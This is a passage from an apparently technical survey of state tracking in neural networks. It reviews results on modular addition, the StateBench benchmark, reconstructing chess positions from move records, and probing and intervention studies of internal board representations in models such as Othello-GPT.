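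The table gives results for a six-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM on sequences of up to 30 numbers. The training target was either the final answer only, the running total at every input position, or the list of running totals after the whole sequence. With a modulus of 2, the task is parity.

| Modulus | Training signal | Transformer, all of length 30 | Transformer, lengths 2 to 30 | LSTM, all of length 30 | LSTM, lengths 2 to 30 |
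|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Final answer only | Not learned | Not learned | 309 | 54 |
| 2 | Total at every position | 1,200 | 11,700 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Totals after the sequence | 20 | 1,000 | 8,600 | 37,100 |
| 5 | Total at every position | 20,800 | Not learned | 31 | 47 |
| 5 | Totals after the sequence | 34 | 1,700 | 44,000 | 2.1 million |

When the transformer wrote the running totals after the sequence, it learned to handle a single length from a few dozen examples, but needed about 50 times as many for a mixture of lengths. Writing out the totals lets it look back at earlier ones, a kind of written reasoning covered in a later section. The LSTM did badly in this format because it has to remember the whole input before it starts writing. When it gave a total at every position instead, it learned from a handful of sequences.

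Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much learning one length helps with another. Their sharing factor is the total data needed to train a separate model for each length, divided by the data needed to train one model for all lengths. A factor above 1 means that the lengths share a method. The factor was far above 1 for recurrent networks in the formats that suit them. For transformers it was about 1 or lower in every format. It fell to 0.28 for addition with the totals written afterwards, meaning that the separate models together needed about a quarter of the data that a single model did. The pattern was the same for composing permutations and for small transformers in the style of Llama 3 and Pythia.

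They propose that a recurrent network has to fit everything it needs into its current state, which pushes it towards a single repeatable update rule. A transformer can recompute the answer from the whole input at every position, so nothing pushes it towards a reusable step. They call the recurrent tendency an "induction bias", after proof by induction. The results on longer sequences fit this account. At twice the maximum training length, the transformer's accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of chance in every setting, while the LSTM trained with a total at every position stayed perfect on both tasks in the table.

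Extra layers helped the transformer learn sequences of the lengths used in training. On parity with mixed lengths up to 30 and a running total at every position, a two-layer transformer needed about 364,000 sequences, compared with 11,700 for six layers. These counts do not carry over to a model trained on trillions of words, because the networks were tiny and trained on only one artificial task.

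### Training directly on the four levels

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests all four levels with matched sequences. Each problem has 2 to 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 assignments, and starts as a sequence of swaps mixed with 1 to 64 overwrites. The self-updating version replaces each swap with additions that give the same values. The overwriting version writes those values directly, and in the write-once version every assignment repeats the variable's initial value. The variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so differences in difficulty should come from the type of update.

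The median problem is sensitive at 8% of its steps in the two easier levels, 76% in self-updating and 75% in swaps.

The researchers trained six kinds of network with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000, 250 times the longest training length. The transformers learned write-once and overwriting tasks within the training range but did not fully learn swaps even there. A transformer without position encodings failed as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length, while one with RoPE worked up to about ten times that length, roughly 2,500 assignments.

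Networks built from Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on the first three levels. They learned swaps perfectly within the training range. The version with only positive eigenvalues failed as soon as sequences exceeded that range, while the version that also allowed negative ones stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved like Gated DeltaNet alone.

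Trained networks can do worse or better than theory suggests. In theory, a transformer can track write-once variables at any length and Gated DeltaNet can track swaps at any length, but training did not find weights that do either. Gated DeltaNet with only positive eigenvalues did better than expected on self-updating tasks, for which theory guarantees only a partial ability.

Swap problems with higher sensitivity were harder, even for networks that had learned the task within the training range. Presenting the training sequences in order of rising sensitivity had almost no effect, apart from a small gain for the RoPE transformer at lengths it had seen in training.

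### Released models

Models trained on ordinary text did worse than models trained on the task. The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter models from the open Olmo 3 family, a transformer and a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, along with smaller models of 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters trained on the same text. Each model chose among five final states, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The training on ordinary text used passages of up to 8,000 tokens, then passages of up to 64,000.

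On write-once problems, every model did well except the 275-million-parameter transformer, which fell to chance on sequences longer than its initial training passages. On overwriting problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy dropped further beyond that length. On swaps, every model was at chance at every length. At these scales, size therefore helped only on the two easier levels.

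These figures are each model's best result across six wordings of the same problems, so they overstate its typical performance. The wordings included program code, instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells, coloured cubes, and people moving between rooms. Another hid the assignments as "magic numbers" in an essay, a format taken from RULER, a well-known test of long inputs. On write-once problems, the small models were almost perfect in the RULER format and close to chance with spreadsheet cells, although the underlying sequences were identical. The 7-billion-parameter models also coped with longer sequences in the RULER format. A model's score on a single wording is therefore weak evidence of its general ability to track state. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since RULER-style text has been public for years.

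The researchers also tested four proprietary models released in September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state, so guessing would almost never succeed. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems. On self-updating and swapping problems, accuracy declined with length and fell to chance once inputs were between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

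A model could score near zero at these lengths even if it performs individual swaps with high accuracy. The longest problems use roughly 12 to 15 tokens per assignment, so 10,000 to 64,000 tokens correspond to about 700 to 5,000 assignments. By the first section's formula for independent errors, a model that is 99.9% reliable per update would get through 700 steps about half the time, but through 5,000 less than 1% of the time. The final scores cannot establish whether the models are this accurate at each step.

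The researchers do not report whether the four models had access to tools. A model that could run code would only need to turn the list of assignments into a short program and execute it, so its score would mostly reflect how accurately it copied a long input.

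## Recovering a chess position from its move record

Chess belongs to the hardest level of state tracking, but unlike the artificial swap problems of the previous section, it has millions of real records. The website Lichess publishes its games every month, and an ordinary program can replay them to get the correct position after each move, so researchers can check a model's answers square by square. The record lists only moves, so a model that names the correct piece on a square has either tracked the moves or guessed from what usually stands there.

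A move in UCI notation names two squares but not the piece that moves. The move f1b5 transfers whatever stood on f1 to b5 and empties f1, so identifying the piece on b5 requires knowing what stood on f1, which may depend on an earlier move. Tracing a knight from c6 back through e5 and f3 to its starting square, g1, takes three such steps. Some moves also change squares that the record does not mention. When White castles kingside, the record includes only the king's move, e1g1, although the rook also moves from h1 to f1. An *en passant* capture removes a pawn from a square that is neither the start nor the end of the capturing move.

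### Querying one piece at a time

In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a transformer only on chess records, starting from random weights. It had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters. They tested what it had learned about the board without any extra training. They appended a starting square to a record, as in the f1 example from the first section, and checked whether the model's highest-ranked destination was legal. Their 1,000 test positions came from 51 to 100 half-moves into a game, and the training data contained none of the records leading up to them.

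| Network | Legal destinations after training on 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Transformer trained with some piece letters | 88.4% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Transformer limited to the last 50 tokens | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |

These figures are for the piece that the player moved next. For a different piece, picked at random from those with a legal move, the transformer trained on 200,000 games reached only 91.9%. Real games consist mostly of sensible moves, so the training data contain few examples of pieces whose only legal moves are bad. Legal-move accuracy therefore depends on both knowledge of the board and learned patterns of good play.

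The second row of the table comes from a method that separates the two. During training, Toshniwal and colleagues put a letter for the type of piece, such as N for a knight, in front of 15% to 25% of the moves. The test records contained none of these letters, but the researchers could add an N to the end of a record and see which square the model predicted next. After the six half-moves of the opening in the first section, f3 and b1 are both correct, because White has knights on both. The model named a correct square 91.3% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 98.2% after 50,000 and 100% after 200,000.

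Each letter also reveals one fact about the board, which helped when data were scarce. With 15,000 games, the letters raised the share of legal destinations by 14 percentage points, even though the test records did not include them. With 200,000 games, they made no clear difference to this share, presumably because the model could work out the same facts from the moves.

The remaining errors show which parts of the board were hardest to follow. Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal predictions for the plain transformer, again out of 1,000 positions:

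| Error | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece on the starting square never moves that way | 168 | 16 | 1 |
| Another piece blocks the path or the destination | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| The move leaves the player's own king in check | 40 | 25 | 12 |

More data almost eliminated errors about the moving piece. The other two kinds of error fell more slowly, because the model can avoid them only by working out the current positions of several pieces from the moves.

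Access to the whole record mattered too. Limiting each layer to the last 50 tokens, or 25 half-moves, lowered the score by about 7 points with 50,000 games. Test records ran from 102 to 200 tokens, but a 12-layer network can pass information back up to 50 tokens per layer, which may explain why the loss was not larger. The table shows a loss of only 2 points with 200,000 games, but that figure is doubtful. The published results for this network match those of a different design, Performer, to the decimal in all five measures, which suggests a copying error. The LSTM, which keeps only a fixed-size summary, did worse than the full transformer at every amount of data.

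Doubling the number of layers to 24 and widening them had little effect by comparison. With 15,000 games, the larger network was worse (67.8% against 74.0%) because it overfitted the small training set. With 200,000 games, it was slightly better (98.2% against 97.7%).

### Predicting the whole position

A model can name a legal destination for one piece while being wrong about pieces elsewhere on the board. Walker and Lyons therefore trained networks to output the full position after every half-move, using the 75 labels described in the first section. The training data were 10 million human games played on Lichess in March 2025, fifty times as many as in the 2021 study. Each half-move was a single token, so one made 80 half-moves earlier was only 80 tokens back.

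Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three linear recurrent networks whose updates are more flexible than those of the earlier Mamba models. The three are Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues (from the previous section), and SLiCE, which updates its state in small blocks of numbers that can mix within each block. They trained each network at four sizes, from 3 million to about 40 million parameters. They chose the settings with 1,728 short training runs, then retrained the best configurations for longer.

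They tested the networks on three sets of 10,000 games. The first consisted of human games from the following month, averaging 69 half-moves. In the second, a program picked legal moves at random until the game ended, after 328 half-moves on average. For the third, they cut the random games to the lengths of the human games, so that it differed from the first only in the kind of play.

| Parameters | Human games: transformer | Human games: recurrent networks | Random games of human length: transformer | Random games of human length: recurrent networks |
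|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million | 26.7% | 41.2–52.0% | 12.4% | 19.4–26.5% |
| About 8 million | 74.4% | 96.6–99.1% | 39.1% | 74.7–88.4% |
| 17 to 21 million | 99.86% | 99.85–99.94% | 92.5% | 94.4–98.1% |
| 35 to 43 million | 99.96% | 99.95–99.99% | 97.4% | 96.6–99.0% |

The figures give the share of positions with all 75 labels correct. On human games, using larger networks removed nearly all the errors and nearly all the differences between designs. At 8 million parameters, the transformer got one position in four wrong, and the best recurrent network got fewer than one in a hundred wrong. At 18 million, all four designs scored above 99.8%.

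Recurrent networks beat the transformer at the smaller sizes, whereas the LSTM lost to it in 2021. Several differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. The newer recurrent designs can make richer updates, and the training set was far larger. Walker and Lyons also gave the networks the correct position as feedback after every move, while the 2021 networks learned only from the next move. Direct feedback at every step also made recurrent networks learn quickly in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments on modular addition.

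### What random games reveal

The transformer with 18 million parameters got 99.86% of positions right in human games and 92.5% in random games of the same length. Its error rate was more than fifty times as high in the random games. All 1,968 different moves in the random games also occur in the training data, so unfamiliar moves cannot explain the difference.

Memorisation does not explain the high scores on human games either. Only 17% of the human test positions, mostly in the opening, followed a move sequence that was also in the training data, and the largest networks still got about 99.95% of the others right. A more plausible explanation is that human games contain regularities that help a network even when it lacks an exact record of every move. Castled kings usually stand on g1 or g8, for example, and a pawn on h6 usually stays there for a while. Random play puts kings in the middle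 of the board and pieces on squares that no player would choose, so a network has to rely on the moves.

Adding parameters also reduced errors on random games of human length, so the networks did not simply become better at exploiting human habits. As the transformer grew from 18 million to about 40 million parameters, the share of positions it got wrong in these games fell from 7.5% to 2.6%. On human games, the task already looked solved at 18 million parameters, so testing only on those games would have missed the remaining errors.

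Errors were also concentrated in particular games. The largest transformer got 97.4% of positions right in random games of human length. If errors were independent, a game with 70 positions, counting the starting one, would be entirely correct about 16% of the time. The observed share was 77%. Some games thus had long runs of wrong positions, as one would expect if a misplaced piece stays misplaced.

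Results differed again on the longer random games, which ran to their natural end. The table shows results for the largest networks. Its last two columns split the errors on these longer games between the 64 squares of the board and the two move counters.

| Network | Human games | Random games of human length | Longer random games | Longer random games: all 64 squares | Longer random games: both counters |
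|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% | 92.1% | 87.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% | 87.4% | 65.9% |

Gated DeltaNet came second on the random games of human length and last on the longer ones. It tracked the board better than the transformer did, but it miscounted the moves. One counter gives the current move number, and the other gives the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for declaring draws. A position with a perfect board but a wrong move number scores zero, so the headline score understates how well Gated DeltaNet tracked the pieces.

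The networks rarely got through a long game without a mistake. At the largest size, they got every position right in 4% to 11% of the longer random games, compared with 74% to 89% of random games cut to human length.

### Accuracy as the game goes on

Averages over a whole game do not show when a network starts to fail, so Walker and Lyons also measured accuracy in blocks of 20 half-moves. These are the results of the largest networks on the longer random games:

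| Half-moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.34% | 20.74% | 0.00% |
| 500–520 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

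All four networks were nearly perfect at the start, but none got a single complete position right after 500 half-moves. The transformer's accuracy declined steadily, then collapsed between 320 and 420 half-moves. Gated DeltaNet was among the best until about 180 half-moves but had almost completely failed by 260.

Most of these failures involved very few wrong labels. In the block from 240 to 260 half-moves, Gated DeltaNet still got 98.6% of labels right, or about one wrong label out of 75 per position. Even after 500 half-moves, the four networks got between two and five labels wrong on average. One wrong square can be enough to fail a task that needs the exact position, but the networks still had most of the board right.

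Part of the collapse probably comes from the length of the training games, which averaged under 70 half-moves. Human games very rarely reach 500 half-moves, so the training data contained almost no move numbers above 250, and a network would be unlikely to output one. It would then fail every position at that length even if it placed all the pieces correctly. But the networks also misplaced pieces, as the column for the 64 squares shows, and the decline began within the first 100 half-moves, a length that human games often reach.

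The theory in the previous section predicts that networks do better if they can reverse the sign of stored content. Walker and Lyons tested this by comparing Gated DeltaNet with a version that has the same number of parameters but allows only positive eigenvalues. On random games of human length, allowing negative eigenvalues helped by 8 points at 8 million parameters and by 2 points at 17 million, but at 35 million the restricted version was ahead by 0.15 points. The theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, and a larger network may have enough capacity to handle games of human length without sign reversals.

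Each configuration had one final training run, so small differences between designs could come from chance in training. The large differences, such as the gap between human and random games, appeared in every design at every size.

### Released models and position strings

General language models learn chess from text, among everything else they read, and researchers can test them by giving them a record and asking for the position. The usual format for the answer is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes a position in one line. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the line is:

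r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4

The eight groups are the rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares, so 2n4p means two empty squares, a black knight, four empty squares and a black pawn. A single wrong digit makes the whole line wrong. The remaining fields mean that White is to move, that both players may still castle on either side, that no *en passant* capture is possible, that the last half-move was a pawn move or a capture, and that the game is at move 4.

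Early results were poor. In *ChessGPT* (2023), two general models scored below 10% when converting move records to FEN, on a 0–100% measure of similarity to the correct string. Training on chess data made a model much better at locating individual pieces, but recovering the complete board remained harder.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, objected to any string comparison. A predicted board that is correct except for a missing king has more than 98% of its squares right, but nobody could play on from it. They instead measured whether the predicted board allows the same play as the true one. A program plays m random legal moves from the predicted board, and the score, p_m, is the share of such sequences that are also legal from the true board.

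They applied this to GPT-4o, a model without a separate reasoning phase, on 10,000 Lichess games cut to between 5 and 50 moves. The records were in PGN, the standard format for complete games, which uses the SAN move notation described in the first section. With four random moves, the average score p₄ fell from about 0.6 at 5 moves to 0.015 at 50. Random boards after 5 moves scored about 0.0008.

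The fall from 0.6 to 0.015 overstates how much the model's written board worsened. All four moves must be legal, so an error that affects one move in three would leave only about 20% of the sequences valid. Harang and colleagues report that the chance of a legal next move stayed close to one, which suggests that the model could still produce a legal move when its written board was unreliable. The result also depends on the prompt, and they warn that asking for intermediate steps could change it substantially.

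PGN2FEN, Aidan Cooper's May 2025 benchmark, counts a predicted FEN line as correct only if it matches the true one exactly. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes PGN2FEN's findings as failures of reconstruction and legality over long games, in line with the decline for GPT-4o.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested language models at their lowest reasoning setting and found that each successive GPT version made illegal moves less often. The chess engine Lc0, which keeps an explicit board, made none. Even among legal moves, the quality of every language model's play declined steadily as positions became less likely to resemble the training data, a pattern similar to the gap between human and random games.

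### Runs with reasoning tokens

A model that answers directly has to work out the position in one pass through its layers. A model can instead write down the board after each move in its reasoning tokens, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Each step then needs only the latest written board and the next move, not the whole record. The accuracy of the final position depends on the accuracy of every step, as in the first section's formula.

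Simply repeating the record seems to help. The software developer Willison reported on his blog in 2024 that experimenters got better moves from OpenAI's models by having them repeat the entire record before giving the next move. Repetition puts the old moves close to the answer and gives the model more steps to process them, though it does not itself compute the position.

ChessQA tests position updates in a more controlled way. The model receives a FEN line for a position at least 30 half-moves into a real game, followed by 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 further half-moves in UCI notation. It must return the exact FEN line for the resulting position. The 300 questions of this type are part of a group of 1,100 on basic rules, which also includes tasks such as listing a piece's legal moves. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort answered 97% of the group correctly. Even if all of its roughly 33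 errors were on position updates, it would have answered about 89% of those questions correctly.

Wen and colleagues also ran six models with and without reasoning on the whole benchmark, which includes tactics and judging who is ahead:

| Model | Without reasoning mode | With reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 51.8% |

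Reasoning mode raised the score by an average of 14.7 percentage points across all six models. Larger models also scored higher, at least within families. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. These scores do not measure position tracking alone. The runs without reasoning mode also included written reasoning, because every prompt included an instruction to analyse step by step. GPT-5 wrote about 1,200 tokens per question in those runs and about 9,100 with reasoning mode, so the comparison is between a short and a long written analysis.

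GPT-5's mistakes still included misread boards, with knights on the wrong squares or pieces that did not exist. To measure the effect of such errors, Wen and colleagues added a list of every piece and its square to the prompts for two weaker models. This raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The original prompts already contained the complete position as a FEN line, so the models had lost points by failing to decode it.

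Chess matches give further evidence, though their results also depend on the quality of play. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) set up games between 13 language models in four modes. In "bullet" mode, the model saw the board and had to move without writing any reasoning, and nearly all the models played badly. In "blindfold" mode, it saw only the previous moves, spread over a conversation, and could reason about them. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, played competently in this mode, as did two models without a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They could hardly have done so without some representation of the position. However, most models in the matches also received a list of the legal moves, because they could not play effectively without it. The list shows where many of the player's own pieces stand, which makes blindfold play easier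 than working from the move record alone. *LLM Chess* (2025), which pits models against a weak opponent, also found a clear gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and many leading models had trouble finishing their games.

These results don't show how far a reasoning model can follow a whole game. The ChessQA updates cover about 8 half-moves on average. If GPT-5's success rate on them was at the lower limit of 89%, it got about 98.5% of single updates right, and with independent errors it would follow 80 half-moves without a mistake about 31% of the time. If it made no errors on the updates, the benchmark would set no upper limit on how many half-moves it could follow. The tested models also date from January 2026 or earlier, and their successors may do considerably better.

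## Whether models keep a running state inside

A model can answer the previous section's tests correctly in several ways. It might update an internal board after every move, work out the board from the whole record each time, or rely on how people usually play. To tell these apart, researchers examine a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each point in the sequence. They can read the board from the activations of networks trained on game records, and some of these networks use it to choose moves. There is much less evidence that transformers update such a state step by step.

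### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network without changing the network. Suppose a layer produces 512 numbers at each position. A linear probe for one chess square multiplies them by a 512 × 13 table of learned weights and applies softmax, which gives a probability for each of the 13 possible contents of the square. If the probe predicts the square's contents correctly in games it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. For comparison, researchers also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, because a probe can score well just by learning what usually stands on each square.

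A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention. They edit the activations to represent a different state, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output fits the new state. The input text stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit. In a variant called activation patching, they copy in activations from a run on a different input.

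### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The record of a game lists the squares played but not the flips, and a disc can change colour many times. An 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

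Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on a random network. A probe with two layers got 1.7% wrong, against at least 25% on a random network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues then edited the activations until this probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

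The linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. These labels swap each turn, so no single direction in the activations stands for "black" throughout the game. With the new categories, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's colour, with 0.10 errors per position against 2.72 without the edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, which recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

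Othello-GPT has to work out the board largely in parallel from the whole record of moves, because it has too few layers to replay a full game move by move. In a transformer, a result can reach a later position only through a higher layer, so Othello-GPT's 8 layers allow a chain of at most 8 updates, while a game has up to 60 moves.

The network also seems to use shortcuts. From about the 30th move, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. The network was still using the board late in the game, because editing it changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that their probes read a square best when its contents had been the same for some time, and less well when they had just changed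 or had not changed for a very long time.

### A chess model trained on characters

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models trained on human games also develop an internal representation of the board. He trained two transformers to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as ordinary move text with a vocabulary of 32 characters. Unlike Walker and Lyons's networks, the transformers never received the correct position as feedback.

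| | 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 16 layers, 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Squares the linear probe read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same, on a network with random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Moves legal on the altered board, after the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Moves legal on the altered board, without the edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |

For the last two rows, Karvonen took 5,000 positions, found a piece that the model was about to move, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, leaving the move text unchanged. The edited model usually played moves that would be legal if the piece were gone. Without the edit, it often moved that piece. The intervention therefore shows that the model uses its internal board, though the edits also blurred the positions of other pieces.

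The larger model made fewer than half as many errors per square as the smaller one. But if errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that only 77% of boards were correct on all 64 squares. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would raise that share. The input was limited to 1,023 characters, or about 92 moves by each player, so the experiment does not cover very long games.

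Karvonen also found that the models estimate how strong the players are. After 20 random opening moves, the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a direction for "high skill" to the model's activations raised the win rate to 43.2%. A model that plays badly in an unusual position may therefore be imitating weak players rather than losing track of the board.

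### Legal moves from an inconsistent world

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model keeps an accurate state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the game so far, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

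Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They trained transformers on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. One new test took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. Another test forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

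| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe names the current intersection | Two routes to one place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 6% |
| Altered shortest paths | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 4% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first two models did almost perfectly on legal turns and on the probe, but failed after a few detours. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained physically impossible streets. The probe and the new test can give different results because a probe learns to ignore differences between two routes to the same place, while the model's next prediction may still depend on them.

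Othello-GPT passed these tests when trained on random games but not when trained on championship games. Large language models had the same weakness on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 treated them alike only 21% of the time. Larger models did better within the same family. Llama 3 scored 18% with 8 billion parameters and 25% with 70 billion, and two sizes of Qwen 1.5 scored 21% and 53%.

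For chess, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each and played against them. Their strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the models always replied legally. For models trained on random games in the usual way, more data helped against an opponent that moved at random, but barely helped against the strongest one:

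| Random training games | Games with an illegal reply, random opponent | Games with an illegal reply, strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67% | 97% |

A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of games against the random opponent. This is consistent with Karvonen's result, since a model whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time would make at least one illegal move in about 10% of 50-move games.

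Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their models the board that a probe reads has no causal role in the next move. In one test, they chose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. The model trained on 10 million random games then replied illegally in 54% of games, fewer than when it faced random moves. Their conclusion conflicts with the results of Karvonen's interventions, but they read the board from the last layer. In Karvonen's smaller model, edits to the fifth layer alone worked 85.5% of the time, while edits to the eighth (last) layer worked only 42.5% of the time, about the rate without any edit. The last layer may still contain traces of a board that the network used earlier.

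### Combining updates in pairs

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how transformers compute a state. They trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the current order after each one. Most tests used Pythia-160M.

One study used activation patching to find which earlier positions mattered at each layer. The researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then ran the model on the changed version while copying in activations from the original run for all positions up to a chosen point. If this restored the original answer, the copied activations still carried the information the model needed.

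The results fitted the pairing scheme from the theory of shortcuts rather than a model that applies one rearrangement after another. In the pairing scheme, the stretch of sequence covered doubles with each layer. At layer l, a position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements, which becomes the current state only once the stretch reaches back to the start. Covering 100 rearrangements takes seven doublings.

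Some models added a heuristic to pairing. They first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used pairing to choose among the rest. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different methods. Model size had little effect on which method a model learned, but the network design and starting weights did matter. Models that used pairing alone generally handled longer sequences better.

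### Gathering facts at the last token

These networks were trained specifically on rearrangements. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, instead studied pretrained language models on plain English. Each text describes seven boxes and their contents, lists operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

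If the model kept a running state, its activations at the end should show the contents of every box. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to find the location of every object and another to find only the contents of the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for all boxes stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned, where chance is about 12%. Probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. Earlier layers also did not show that box's earlier states, which they would if the model applied the operations in order. The model instead collected the relevant facts all at once at the last token, when the question became clear. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

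Removal worked in a crude way. The models put a mark on the removed object that made it less likely as an answer for any box. Such a mark is enough when every object appears only once, as in the original test. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that models would fail in three new situations, and measured how often they wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
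|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the third, it worked for only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the operations right. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, and almost none in the third situation, but the same mechanism still caused errors.

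Tang and colleagues suggest that their models differ from those of Li, Guo and Andreas because the boxes task names its objects. A model asked about Box 1 can look up the sentences that mention it, but a sequence of rearrangements names no objects, so the model has to combine the steps. UCI chess records, which do not name the moving piece, are closer to the rearrangements. Ordinary stories are closer to the boxes, which may be why results on text do not depend simply on model size. Kim and Schuster (2023) found that text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed the boxes task. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports tracking in far smaller models on natural narratives.

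### What a probe can miss

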